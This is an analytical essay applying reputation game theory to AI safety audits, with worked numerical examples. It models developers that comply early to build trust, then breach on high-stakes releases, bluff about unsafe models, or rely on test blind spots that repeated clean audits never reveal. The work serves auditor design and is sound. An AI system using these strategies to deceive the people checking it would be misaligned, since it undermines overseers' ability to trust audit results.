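The auditor is better off being bluffed than knowing the developer's type. If it knew the type from the outset, and the developer knew that it knew, it would certify a committed developer 20 times and a strategic one never. Its expected payoff would then be 0.3 × 20 = 6, well below the 14.58 it gets with bluffing. The committed developer is worse off with bluffing because, although it complies in every round, the auditor's refusals near the end leave it with about 16 certificates on average instead of the 20 it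 deserves.

A strategic developer gets at most one undeserved certificate, because the first breach exposes it. Its chance of getting one is about a third, since the auditor has often stopped certifying by the time of the breach.

Adding more rounds lengthens only the honest phase, so in a series of 100 audits the strategic developer would be certain to comply in the first 94. Shortening the series from 20 audits to five would put the starting reputation of 0.3 below the threshold of 0.328, and the auditor would refuse to certify every time. A developer less likely to be committed needs a longer series to be certified. If the chance of commitment were one in a thousand, the auditor would certify only with 31 or more rounds to go.

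### Cheating when the stakes are high

So far, every round has had the same stakes. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a player who must decide whether to trust an informant. The player doesn't know whether the informant is a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the player to get things wrong. An enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low, because this makes its later lies more believable, and lies once the stakes are high enough.

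*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) gives a wartime example. The Germans gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept it transmitting to Moscow. At first the messages included accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the network when a lie would do the most damage.

A developer could do the same with an endless series of audits. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and it expects a certificate worth 1 in every later round. These future certificates are worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 today. A breach that ends them all is worthwhile if it gains the developer more than 9. A breach in an ordinary round gains only 1, so the developer complies. But suppose one model release is worth ten times the usual amount, so that certification brings 10 with compliance and 20 without. Complying is then worth 10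 + 9 = 19 and breaching is worth 20, so the developer breaches, however many audits it has passed.

If the auditor can see that the stakes are high, it should not promise a certificate based on the developer's record, but it could grant one with some probability. For a release worth k times the usual amount, the expected gain from breaching is k times the probability of certification, so that probability must be at most 9 / k for a strategic developer to have any reason to comply. The limit is 0.9 for a release worth ten times the usual amount, but only 0.09 for one worth 100 times. At 100 times, a committed developer would get a certificate for its most valuable release less than a tenth of the time.

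Another response is to avoid having one very large round. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), one of the players chooses how to spread the total stakes over time. The player who receives advice may have a hidden bias, so the adviser has to decide how far to trust. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and grow, and the greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. A biased player often imitates an unbiased one early on because most of the value is still to come. Both players want to spread the total over as many rounds as they can. This doesn't remove the temptation at the end, when the stakes are largest, but it gives a biased player more chances to reveal itself while mistakes do little damage.

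### What could act as a last round for an AI developer

Real audits have no agreed last round, which is an obvious objection to the 20-round example. AI developers expect to keep releasing models, and nobody announces in advance which audit will be the last. Selten's argument starts from the last possible round, so it doesn't apply when the number of rounds has no upper limit. Even a developer known to be strategic may then comply for fear of losing all later certificates, as in the endless game described earlier, although worse equilibria also exist. Mailath (2007) explains in *Reputation Effects* that the possibility of a committed type matters in endless games mainly because it rules out some of these worse equilibria.

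A random end that neither side can predict works like discounting. Suppose each audit has a 5% chance of being the last and the developer otherwise cares equally about all rounds. Its discount factor is then 0.95, and if each certificate is worth 1, receiving one in every future round is worth 19. The developer never knows how many rounds remain, so the coin-tossing phase of the example never begins.

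I think the objection defeats the exact timetable in the example, but the underlying worry remains because a developer can conclude that its reputation will soon be worth little without knowing an exact date. Insolvency is the clearest case. If a company with a discount factor of 0.9 also has a 30% chance of failing before each new round, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Its future certificates are then worth only about 1.7, so a release worth twice the usual value would be enough to tempt it to bluff.

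*Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) models a similar problem in lending, where some borrowers can choose between good and bad projects. These borrowers may start with bad projects because they have no reputation worth protecting, then switch to good ones if they are lucky enough not to default. They return to bad projects when too little time remains for their reputation to matter. The 20-round example, in which good behaviour always comes first, leaves out the early phase, when a new AI developer may have as little reason to be careful as a failing one.

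A developer might also leave the business or sell itself. A sale is less dangerous if the buyer pays for the company's good name, since the owners then still lose money when they damage it. But the managers who decide whether to cut corners may plan to leave long before the company does, and their decisions depend on their own horizon. A developer that expects an old breach to be discovered is in a similar position, because it will soon lose its reputation whatever it does.

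A falling market can weaken the incentive more gradually. In *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022) model a player whose return rises with both its reputation and stakes that change at random. A weak player can stay in the game or leave it for good, and its choice depends only on the current stakes and the lowest level they have reached. If the value of an AI developer's future releases fell, its reputation would protect less, even if the company were in no danger of closing.

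The last possibility is a release so valuable that nothing afterwards matters much to the developer, such as a model it expects to put it permanently ahead of its competitors. This is the high-stakes round from Sobel's theory. A developer can face it without being in financial trouble, and the developer most likely to face it is a successful one with an excellent record.

These events are dangerous because the developer may see them coming before the auditor does. Suppose the auditor knows only the probability h that the developer secretly regards this round as its last. A strategic developer breaches in that case and complies otherwise. With a reputation of 0.3, the probability of compliance is 1 − 0.7h, so the auditor goes on certifying as long as h is below about 0.29. At h = 0.1, the auditor's expected payoff from a certificate falls from 1 to 0.65. The certificate is still worth giving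 on average, but the developer will breach in 7% of such rounds. Information about the developer's finances or plans for a sale would help the auditor identify those rounds, although safety tests cover neither.

### What people do in the laboratory

Few people would work out the probabilities in the table, so real behavior might not match them. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested a lending game with much the same structure. In each of eight rounds, a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan decided whether to repay it. Most borrowers earned more by not repaying, but each borrower had a small chance of being assigned payoffs that made repayment more attractive.

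After many repetitions of the eight-round game, the participants behaved roughly as predicted. Borrowers who had reason to default repaid in the early rounds and defaulted more often towards the end. But they repaid later into the game and more often than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders came to the experiment with a "homemade" belief, an extra 0.17 probability that a borrower would prefer to repay. Adding 0.17 to the starting reputation in the audit example would lengthen the period of certain compliance from 14 rounds to 16.

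That explanation has not held up well. Other experimenters later got similar results from a version of the same game with the original payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts, and homemade beliefs could not account for the shift. The general pattern of early honesty and late cheating is therefore better supported than the exact probabilities the theory predicts.

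Part of the difficulty is that experimenters can't control what participants believe about each other's honesty. *An experimental study of the repeated trust game with incomplete information* (Anderhub, Güth and Engelmann, 1999) used a robot to play the trustworthy type, so there really was a player committed to being trustworthy. Ettinger and Jehiel did this too, in an experiment much closer to Sobel's theory and to the problem of a high-stakes release.

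The 417 participants, mostly students in Paris, played 20-round games in pairs. In each round a sender told a receiver which of two states was true, and the receiver chose a number between them according to how much they believed the message. The receiver then learned whether the message had been true. In the main version, one sender in five was a machine that never lied. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's number was from the truth. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

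In equilibrium, about 14% of the human senders should tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. If more of them did so, receivers would learn to distrust the fifth message, and the senders would have wasted four rounds helping them. In the experiment, 28% of human senders did so, and they earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier.

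Telling the truth for four rounds and then lying in the fifth worked because receivers put too much trust in the sender's record. After four true messages, they trusted the sender about as much in the fifth round as in the fourth, although the sender was more likely to be a human planning this trick than a truthful machine. Among receivers who had seen no lies before the fifth round, 57% trusted the sender more with every message, including the decisive one. Only 24% grew more trusting at first and then became cautious when the stakes rose. Senders also departed from the theory. Doubling the weight of the fifth round should have made the trick more common, but its frequency fell to 19%.

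Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results with a model in which three quarters of the players ignore how the other side's behaviour depends on the history of the game. Such a receiver assumes that a dishonest sender lies half the time in every round, and so treats each true message as strong evidence that the sender is honest. An auditor would make the same mistake by treating a run of clean audits of minor releases as evidence about how the developer will act on a major one.

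The receivers in the main version had not been told what the human senders stood to gain, which may partly explain why the trick worked on them. In another version, the experimenters explained both sides' payoffs to everyone. The trick still worked the first two times people played the 20-round game, earning senders 375 and 386 points against 298 and 257 for other tactics. From the third game on, it had no significant advantage. An auditor of AI developers is better informed than the receivers in the main version, since it usually has a fair idea of what a certificate is worth to the company. But even the students who knew the payoffs needed two complete games to learn to resist the trick, each with a lie exposed at once, and an auditor may get only one game.

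## What a good reputation guarantees a patient developer

An endless series of audits has no last round to reason back from, and it usually has too many equilibria to work out one by one. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided this problem by asking how badly a patient player could do in any equilibrium.

The patient player in their theorem faces short-lived opponents, such as a series of auditors who know the developer's record but care only about the certificate they are deciding on. A patient enough player gets at least almost as much, in every equilibrium, as it would have earned by publicly committing to its best action, provided the opponents see some chance, however small, that it is committed to that action. In the numerical example, a developer that could bind itself to meet the standard would get a certificate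 worth 1 in every round. A patient strategic developer can count on an average of nearly 1, even though it can't bind itself.

### Counting the auditor's mistakes

The proof is short if the auditor always learns afterwards what the developer did. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, counts the rounds in which the auditor wrongly refuses a certificate. Suppose the developer complies in every round. The auditor refuses only if it thinks the probability of compliance is 0.8 or less. When it learns that the developer complied, Bayes' rule divides the developer's reputation by that probability, so the reputation grows by a factor of at least 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Five such rounds raise a reputation of 0.3 to at least about 0.92. A sixth would raise it above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The auditor can therefore wrongly refuse at most five times, however long the series lasts.

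The 20-round example also had five rounds in which the auditor might refuse, because a clean record in each of those rounds had to raise the developer's reputation by the same factor of 1.25.

The original table gives a refused developer 0. If the developer has already paid for the safety work when the auditor refuses, −1 is more realistic. In the worst case, all five refusals come at the start. The developer's average payoff, with later rounds discounted by δ, is then

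−(1 − δ⁵) + δ⁵ = 2δ⁵ − 1,

or about 0.90 if δ is 0.99. The developer always has the option of complying throughout, so it must get at least this much in any equilibrium, whatever it actually does.

The guarantee shrinks quickly for less patient developers, to 0.55 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.18 at 0.9. It also depends on the starting reputation. If the chance of commitment were one in a thousand, the auditor could wrongly refuse 30 times, and the guarantee at a discount factor of 0.99 would be 0.48.

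The auditor does not have to become convinced that the developer is committed. In the 20-round example, the auditor certified for 14 rounds while the developer's reputation stayed at 0.3. Mailath and Samuelson stress that only the probability of the committed type enters the calculation, so the other strange types the auditor can imagine make no difference.

Real audits miss breaches and raise false alarms, so a clean result is less of a surprise to an auditor who doubted the developer. The same two economists extended their theorem to such audits in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). Mailath and Samuelson give a newer proof that measures the error in the auditor's forecast of each result by relative entropy, an average of logarithms of probability ratios. For a developer that always complies, these errors add up to at most −ln 0.3, or about 1.20,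 over the whole series. If the auditor sees the developer's conduct directly, each wrong refusal adds at least −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 to this total, so there can again be at most five wrong refusals.

Suppose instead that the detection rate is 50% and that 10% of audits of a complying developer raise a false alarm. An auditor who expects compliance with probability 0.8 forecasts a clean audit with probability 0.82, but the true probability is 0.90. This error, measured by relative entropy, is only about 0.025, so the expected number of wrong refusals can be as high as 48. At a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee falls from 0.90 to about 0.04, and restoring it to 0.90 would take a discount factor of about 0.999. Weak audits therefore also hurt honest developers, who need much longer to prove themselves.

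### When a refusal hides the evidence

The counting argument fails if the auditor learns nothing when it refuses. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a customer who decides whether to buy before the firm decides how much effort to make. If the customer doesn't buy, nobody finds out what the firm would have done. So there is an equilibrium in which customers never buy and the firm earns nothing, even though it might be committed to high effort.

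Audits have the same problem if a developer needs a certificate to release a model. If the auditor refuses, the model isn't released, so nobody learns whether the developer would have maintained its safeguards. The developer's reputation stays at 0.3, so the next auditor also refuses, whether the developer is committed or strategic.

As one remedy, Pei (2020) points out in *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* that a few customers who always buy would keep the firm's conduct visible. An auditor could do something similar by continuing to check the developer's work after refusing a certificate, or by allowing an occasional small trial release. But both methods work slowly if used only occasionally. If the auditor sees what the developer did after only one refusal in 20, five surprises take about 100 refusals on average.

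A developer may not survive that long. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) is about games that can end early because of what the players do. If the game is likely to end before the opponents have used up their possible mistakes, the guarantee may be worthless. For example, a guarantee of at most five refusals doesn't help a start-up whose investors leave after three.

### An auditor that also looks ahead

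A government institute or an auditor with a standing contract also cares about later rounds, which can remove the guarantee that a good record gives a developer. A short-lived auditor certifies if it expects compliance in the current round. A long-lived auditor also has to consider how the certificate will affect the developer's later conduct, and the developer's record may contain no evidence about this.

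In the numerical example with its original payoffs, suppose the auditor certifies only every other round while the developer complies in all of them. The auditor could gain 1 by issuing an extra certificate, but suppose it believes that a strategic developer would respond by breaching in every later round. It could then expect to gain only from a committed developer, an average of 0.3 per round. The existing pattern is worth 0.5 per round, so a patient auditor keeps to it. The developer gets half the certificates it deserves, however patient it is. The auditor never learns whether its belief is correct, because it never issues the extra certificate.

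Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, showed that the guarantee survives if the patient player's favourite commitment already holds the opponent to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff anyone can force on it. The opponent can't be forced any lower, so it chooses its best response. In the chain store game, for example, a rival facing a store that always fights can do no better than stay away and get 0. In an audit, the developer's favourite commitment is to comply, which gives the auditor 1 when it could get 0 by refusing, so the auditor has something to lose. The guarantee is therefore weaker here because both sides gain from compliance.

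Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from Schmidt in which the feared reaction could really happen. There is a 10% chance that the patient player is a type that punishes any departure from the established pattern. Its opponent earns almost 9.5 per round by keeping to the pattern and at most 9.1 by departing from it. For some payoffs, the patient player can get hardly more than it could have secured without a reputation.

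One way to restore the guarantee for a developer that is much more patient than its auditor, used by Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, is to assume that the patient player sees its opponent's actions only imperfectly. The patient player then sometimes has each of its reactions by mistake, so the opponent learns what would follow each of its own choices. I doubt that this assumption holds for certificates, because a developer knows whether it got one. It is more plausible for the thoroughness of an inspection, which the developer can't fully observe. The developer has to be more patient when there is less noise in what it observes.

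Evans and Thomas (1997) need no such noise, but their auditor must believe that the developer might be an unusual committed type. As Mailath and Samuelson explain, this type punishes its opponent for one round the first time the opponent fails to cooperate, for two rounds the second time, and so on. Such a developer would respond to each unwanted refusal with a longer period of bad conduct than the last. Mailath and Samuelson warn that such complicated types are harder to justify than one that always behaves well.

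In both theories, if the auditor is also fairly patient, the developer can secure almost the highest payoff that leaves the auditor no worse off than if it always refused. In the numerical example this maximum is 1.2 per round, which the developer gets by complying in four rounds out of five and always receiving a certificate. Over those five rounds, the auditor gains a total of 4 when the developer complies and loses 4 when it doesn't. Restoring the guarantee can therefore eliminate the auditor's entire gain from the developer's good conduct.

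A good reputation may not guarantee a developer much if the auditor is equally patient. Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that with equal patience and only a small doubt about the informed player's type, almost any outcome that gives both sides more than their minimum can arise, just as if there were no doubt. According to Wolitzky, a more patient developer is willing to spend more rounds proving itself, but an equally patient auditor needs correspondingly more proof before it has to respond.

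This problem can persist even when both players agree on the best outcome. Wolitzky describes a game by Cripps and Thomas in which two players each earn 1 if both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise. Each has a small chance of being committed to that action, yet in some equilibria both earn almost nothing. A large AI company and a government auditor may be closer to equally patient than to the company being far more patient, so I would not assume that the company's record guarantees it much.

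Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, study players who don't discount the future. They assume that each player knows its own payoffs, and that the others can punish it as harshly as possible without knowing its type. Refusing a certificate is such a punishment, since it leaves a strategic developer with 0 whatever its costs. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium has the same payoffs as one in which all players reveal their types, so a secret type has no lasting value. This result does not extend to players who discount the future, even very patient ones. If several players have secrets, the undiscounted game may have no equilibrium. In the discounted version of one of their games, about contributing to a shared good, the players can instead end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

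### When careful conduct is bad news about the model

So far, the auditor has cared only about what the developer does. It may also care about a hidden fact that the developer knows and can't change, such as whether the model is safe. Pei shows that the developer may then be unable to build a reputation for good conduct and signal good news about the model at the same time.

Suppose the auditor thinks that developers with unsafe models do the most safety work, because they know they need it. If a developer with a safe model keeps doing the work, the auditor becomes more confident about its conduct but less confident about its model. If it stops, the auditor no longer expects good conduct. Pei proves that this can keep a patient player's payoff strictly below the usual guarantee whenever the opponent's best response to the committed action depends on the hidden fact and committed types are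 rare enough. The proof shows only that this happens for some of the payoffs a patient player could have, so the problem may not arise in every audit.

Pei also gives conditions that rule it out when the opponent has two choices, such as certifying or refusing. The developer must lose something by behaving well and gain from the opponent's trust. Good conduct, trust and the favourable hidden fact must also reinforce one another in both players' payoffs. For example, safety work might take less effort when the model is already safe. Developers with unsafe models will then work hard in every round only if those with safe models do too.

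Under these conditions, the outcome depends on the auditor's initial optimism. In Pei's example of a firm whose product may be of high or low quality, customers trust a hard-working firm if they think high quality is more likely than not. If they start with that belief, a patient firm is guaranteed a payoff of nearly 1 per round if its product is good and nearly 2/3 if it is bad. The guarantee therefore covers a developer that bluffs about its model as well as one that describes it honestly.

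If customers start out too pessimistic, only one pattern of behaviour is possible. Firms with good products always work hard. Firms with bad products decide at the start either to work hard forever or never to do so, and the share that works hard is just small enough for customers to trust a hard-working firm. If a model has a 0.3 chance of being safe and the auditor requires 0.8, about 11% of developers with unsafe models would imitate those with safe ones (ignoring the rare committed types). This equals the limit derived earlier on the share of unsafe models that can ever get a certificate.

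Pei's conditions may fail for the models that matter most. A more capable model can be both harder to make safe and worth more once certified, so its developer may have the strongest reason to fake good conduct.

### Expecting too much of a committed developer

All these results assume that the auditor knows what evidence a committed developer would produce. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows that a very small mistake about this can remove the guarantee when the auditor sees only noisy evidence.

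Suppose again that a complying developer gets a clean audit 90% of the time and a breaching one 50% of the time. The auditor understands this for strategic developers, but believes that a committed one would get clean audits 91% of the time. No conduct can produce this rate in the long run. As the record grows, it therefore fits a strategic developer better than the auditor's idea of a committed one, and the auditor eventually concludes that the developer is strategic. A patient developer can then earn no more than if the auditor had known this from the start. In the numerical example, that is at most

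1 − (1 − 0.9) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75,

compared with a guarantee of nearly 1 for an auditor who makes no mistake.

The theorem applies to an extremely patient developer. Over any realistic number of audits, the size of the auditor's mistake matters a great deal. If the auditor expects a committed developer to get clean audits 91% of the time, the odds that the developer is committed may halve only about once every 1,200 audits. If the auditor expects 99%, those odds halve about every five audits. An auditor who expects a careful company to have a nearly spotless record is making the larger mistake, and could lose faith in such a company within a few years.

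Vong also shows when reputation survives. Suppose the committed type breaches in 10% of rounds, so it gets clean audits 86% of the time, but the auditor thinks the figure is 87%. A strategic developer can produce that figure by breaching in 7.5% of rounds, so it can still build a reputation, though for slightly better conduct than the committed type's. It can't do so if the mistake concerns something it can't influence. If 5% of all audits are inconclusive and the auditor expects only 4% for a committed developer, the developer can't match that expectation however it behaves.

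### Announcing an action and keeping to it

A developer may want to build a reputation for keeping its word rather than for meeting the standard every time. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), a firm privately learns in each round how much good conduct will cost, announces what it will do, and then acts. An honest firm chooses its announcements to suit itself but always does what it announced, while an opportunistic firm can do otherwise. Customers in later rounds learn whether the firm kept its word.

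This flexibility is valuable when costs vary. In their example, high effort earns the firm 1 if its costs are low and customers trust it, but loses it 1 if its costs are high. The firm can also announce low effort, get no customers and earn 0. If costs are low 75% of the time, high effort in every round earns 0.5 on average. If customers believe its announcements, the firm can average 0.75 by promising high effort only when costs are low. For a developer, this would mean telling the auditor before some releases that it hasn't met the standard, and going without a certificate for those releases.

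The possibility that the firm is honest doesn't guarantee this payoff. Customers may believe that only an opportunist would promise high effort. An honest firm then has no reason to promise it, and customers have no reason to change their minds. Fudenberg and colleagues find equilibria in which both kinds of firm always announce low effort and earn nothing.

The guarantee returns if there is a small chance in each round that the firm cannot choose its effort. For example, a contractor who falls ill can do only poor work, and one facing a regulatory inspection with heavy enough penalties has to do good work. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high effort, so the promise no longer proves that the firm is dishonest. Customers are surprised whenever the firm keeps a promise they distrusted, and this can happen only a limited number of times. If each kind of forced round has a 1% chance,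 a patient firm in the example is guaranteed an average payoff of at least about 0.725.

Occasional inspections could therefore make a developer's announcements more credible in rounds without an inspection. For this to work, future auditors have to find out whether the developer did what it announced.

### Betraying trust and rebuilding it

In the audit version of Pei's *Trust and Betrayals* described earlier, compliance lowered the developer's payoff by either 1 or 0.2 per round. A very patient developer that lost 1 by complying could average a payoff of about 1.17 per round. Two constraints produce this figure.

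Let h be the discounted share of rounds in which the higher-cost developer gets a certificate and complies, and l the discounted share in which it gets one and breaches. The auditor refuses a certificate in the remaining rounds. With the auditor's threshold at 0.8, a patient developer needs about four compliant rounds for each breach, so h must be at least 4l.

The other constraint comes from the lower-cost developer, which earns 1.8 from a certificate if it complies and 2 if it breaches. It has no better type to imitate, so it can't average more than 1.8. Copying the higher-cost developer can't earn it more than that either, so 1.8h + 2l must be at most 1.8. The higher-cost developer's best payoff under both constraints is h + 2l ≈ 1.17, with compliance in 78% of rounds, a breach in 20% and a refusal in 2%. The auditor's average payoff is 0.

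In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the lower-cost developer sometimes breaches, so a breach is only weak evidence of higher costs. The higher-cost developer complies less often, so each compliant round improves its reputation and each breach damages it. When its reputation is close to perfect, it breaches for certain and then starts to rebuild. This cycle continues until the auditor stops learning and the developer can no longer profit from keeping its costs secret, which takes longer the more patient the developer is.

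These are the best equilibria for the developer, but it is not guaranteed to get one of them, because a refusal hides its conduct here too.

### Earning trust and exploiting it

In the simplest form of Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, the developer can earn trust by complying in every round, which gives the auditor a payoff of 1 in all but a few rounds. The developer in *A Reputation for Honesty* also earns trust, and secures its payoff by keeping its word. In *Trust and Betrayals*, the developer exploits trust and takes everything the auditor gains from the developer's good conduct. The punishing type in Evans and Thomas's theory can do nearly the same.

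But a developer with a guaranteed payoff may still breach. Suppose the auditor also thinks the developer might be a type that always breaches in slightly less than one round in five, which is just within what the auditor will tolerate. A patient strategic developer can then secure almost 1.2 per round by imitating that type, and the auditor gets almost nothing. Under the conditions in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, this is also the most that a very patient developer can average against short-lived auditors, so it can't keep fooling them most of the time.

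I think the auditor's idea of a good developer matters more than the developer's patience. If the auditor believes that good developers never knowingly breach, a strategic developer can imitate them only by complying. If it believes that even good developers sometimes cut corners, a strategic developer can do the same and keep its reputation. But an auditor with noisy evidence has to forgive some bad results, or it will reject honest developers too.

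## How long a bluff survives imperfect audits and new models

In most of the examples so far, the auditor learned at the end of the round what the developer had done. When the developer bluffs about the model, the auditor may never find out and can rely only on its own audits. How long the bluff lasts then depends mainly on the detection rate, the probability that a single audit finds a breach that exists.

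### What eight clean audits prove

Suppose again that the model has a 0.3 chance of being safe. Each audit has a 0.25 chance of finding the fault in an unsafe model, whatever the earlier audits found, and there are no false alarms. A safe model then passes every audit, while an unsafe one passes n audits in a row with probability 0.75ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, after n clean audits the auditor's belief that the model is safe is

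0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75ⁿ).

This is 0.36 after one clean audit, 0.58 after four and 0.76 after seven. The eighth takes it past the threshold of 0.8, because 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10 and

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10) ≈ 0.81.

An unsafe model therefore has about a 10% chance of getting a certificate, just under the 11% limit for any bluff of this kind. Most of these bluffs end early, since an unsafe model first fails at its fourth audit on average. But an unsafe model that passes the first eight audits will receive four certificates on average before a later audit finds the fault, and if the audits stop, it will keep its certificate indefinitely.

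The number of clean audits needed depends heavily on the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Clean audits needed for a belief of 0.8 | Chance that an unsafe model passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

One audit with a detection rate of 0.9 provides as much evidence as eight with a rate of 0.25. If the audits are yearly, the stronger audit can certify a model while people are using it, but the eight weaker ones would finish after its developer has probably withdrawn it.

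False alarms make repeated audits less useful. If a safe model fails 10% of its audits, a clean audit multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, instead of 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33. The auditor then needs 13 clean audits in a row, and only about a quarter of safe models would pass all 13.

### Flaws that the test cannot find

The calculation assumes that every unsafe model runs the same risk at every audit. Some flaws may be of a kind that the test cannot find at all. Suppose this is true of 30% of unsafe models, while the other 70% still have a 0.25 chance of failing each audit. An unsafe model now passes n audits with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75ⁿ. The second term shrinks towards zero as the audits continue, but the first stays, so the belief can never rise above

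0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.3 / 0.51 ≈ 0.588.

Repeated clean audits can justify a certificate only if the test's blind spot covers less than about 11% of unsafe models, so an auditor who knows about this blind spot will never certify based on this test. An auditor unaware of it will certify after eight clean audits with a belief of 0.81, when the correct figure is 0.54, and will lose an average of about 1.3 per certificate.

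Repeating the same test on the same model may add no information. If the test misses 75% of unsafe models and a second run always gives the same result as the first, the belief rises to 0.36 after the first clean audit and stays there. The auditor also can't use more clean results to learn what share of unsafe models the test misses, since those models produce the same results as safe ones.

### A record that belongs to an older model

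Developers replace their models, and a record earned by one model may say little about the next. Suppose there is one audit per release, with the original detection rate of 0.25 and no blind spot. Each release has a one-half chance of being a fresh draw, a model so different that it has a 0.3 chance of being safe whatever its predecessor was like. Otherwise it is as safe or unsafe as its predecessor. If the auditor's belief about the old model was b, its belief about the new one before the audit is

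m = 0.5 × b + 0.5 × 0.3,

and after a clean audit it is

m / (m + 0.75 × (1 − m)).

The belief is 0.36 after the first release, 0.40 after the second and 0.42 after the third. It stops rising when the gain from a clean audit only offsets the loss from the next release. Setting the new belief equal to the old one, b, gives b² + 2.3b − 1.2 = 0, so b ≈ 0.44. At that point the belief drops to 0.37 when the next model comes out and returns to 0.44 when that model passes its audit. A developer could therefore go through a hundred releases without a failed audit and still not deserve a certificate.

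With one audit per release, the belief can rise above 0.8 only if fewer than one release in ten is a fresh draw. If half of the releases are fresh draws, five clean audits per release would take the belief past 0.8 from the third release onwards. A model with no predecessors needs eight, so the old record saves the auditor about three audits. One audit per release would also be enough in the long run if its detection rate were about 0.7.

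A bad record fades in the same way. If an audit proves that one model is unsafe, the auditor's belief that it is safe falls to zero, but after two more releases with clean audits, the belief about the latest model is back to its starting value of 0.30. The auditor should be slower to forgive if the developer knew about the fault, because that is evidence about the company and remains relevant when the company releases a new model.

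### Why a false reputation eventually disappears

A developer bluffing about its conduct can choose again in every round, so it might comply just often enough to keep its reputation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that it can't do this forever if the auditor's evidence is noisy. In every equilibrium, the auditor eventually learns that the developer is strategic.

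Cripps and colleagues state the theorem's conditions for a long-lived player facing a series of short-lived ones. Every audit result must be possible whatever the developer does, so that a failed audit never proves a breach. A long record of results must still let the auditor work out how often the developer complies. The auditor must also have a single best response to a committed developer, and a strategic developer facing that response must prefer to breach if it ignores later rounds. The numerical example meets these conditions if audits have a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

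Like the proof of Aumann and Maschler's theorem, this one relies on beliefs eventually settling. Suppose a strategic developer's reputation settles at 0.6. Audit results then no longer change it, which is possible only if the auditor expects a strategic developer to produce the same results as a committed one. The auditor must therefore expect compliance in every round, and it certifies. But it will then attribute a failed audit to a false alarm, so a breach gains the developer 1 and barely reduces its later payoffs. The developer breaches, it fails audits more often than a committed developer would, and its reputation changes again. The same contradiction arises at any level between 0 and 1. The reputation can't settle at 1 either, since an auditor who uses Bayes' rule correctly does not become certain of something false, so it must settle at zero.

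The proof is harder if the developer can't tell what the auditor thinks of it, because the developer then doesn't know when it has little to lose from a breach. Cripps and colleagues show that the result still holds if the committed type does not randomise. Most of their results also extend to an auditor who looks ahead.

The eventual loss of reputation is compatible with the guarantee that a patient developer can earn almost as much as a committed one, because the guarantee concerns the developer's average payoff seen from the start, where the early rounds carry the most weight. The loss comes later, and its timing depends on how often the developer breaches. With a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a developer that breaches in every round sees the odds that it is committed halve about every 1.4 audits. If it breaches in one round in five, they halve about every 24 audits,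 and if it breaches in one round in 20, about every 330. With yearly audits, that last case means about 330 years for the odds to halve, so the theorem that reputation is eventually lost gives little assurance against occasional breaches.

Auditors who arrive after the reputation is gone may do badly. In the long run, the two sides play as they would if everyone had known the developer's type from the start. If a refused developer loses 1 by complying, the developer can end up breaching and the auditors refusing in every later round.

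The result changes if a careful developer can never fail an audit, because one failure then proves a breach and the auditor can respond by ending certification for good. With a detection rate of 0.25, a developer that breaches gains 1 now but has a one in four chance of losing every later certificate. A developer with a discount factor of at least 0.8 would rather comply, and it can keep its reputation indefinitely without the auditor ever learning its type. The theorem can also fail to apply when inspection is occasional. In *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025), an agency's reputation determines both how much public money it receives in advance and how closely an administrator checks it. The theorem's conditions fail there, partly because one funding arrangement gives the administrator no way to identify what the agency did.

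A blind spot in a test of the model has much the same effect, because a long record no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones.

### What can keep a reputation alive

Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, list the mechanisms economists have used to explain lasting reputations: types that change over time, opponents with short memories, and competition between several long-lived players. Cripps and colleagues concluded that a theory of lasting reputation needs something to keep renewing uncertainty about types.

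New releases renew the auditor's uncertainty in AI audits, and a change of management might too. This renewal can help the uninformed side. Kartik and colleagues study voters who can replace a politician with a new one of unknown type. If the threat of replacement is too weak to make opportunists work in every period, every equilibrium eventually settles on a politician who would work even without the threat, because voters keep that politician and discard the others. (If the threat is strong enough, there are equilibria in which everyone works, but also others in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking.) Voters benefit because they choose when to replace a politician. With AI models, the developer chooses, and it may replace a safe, well-tested model simply because a newer one will sell better.

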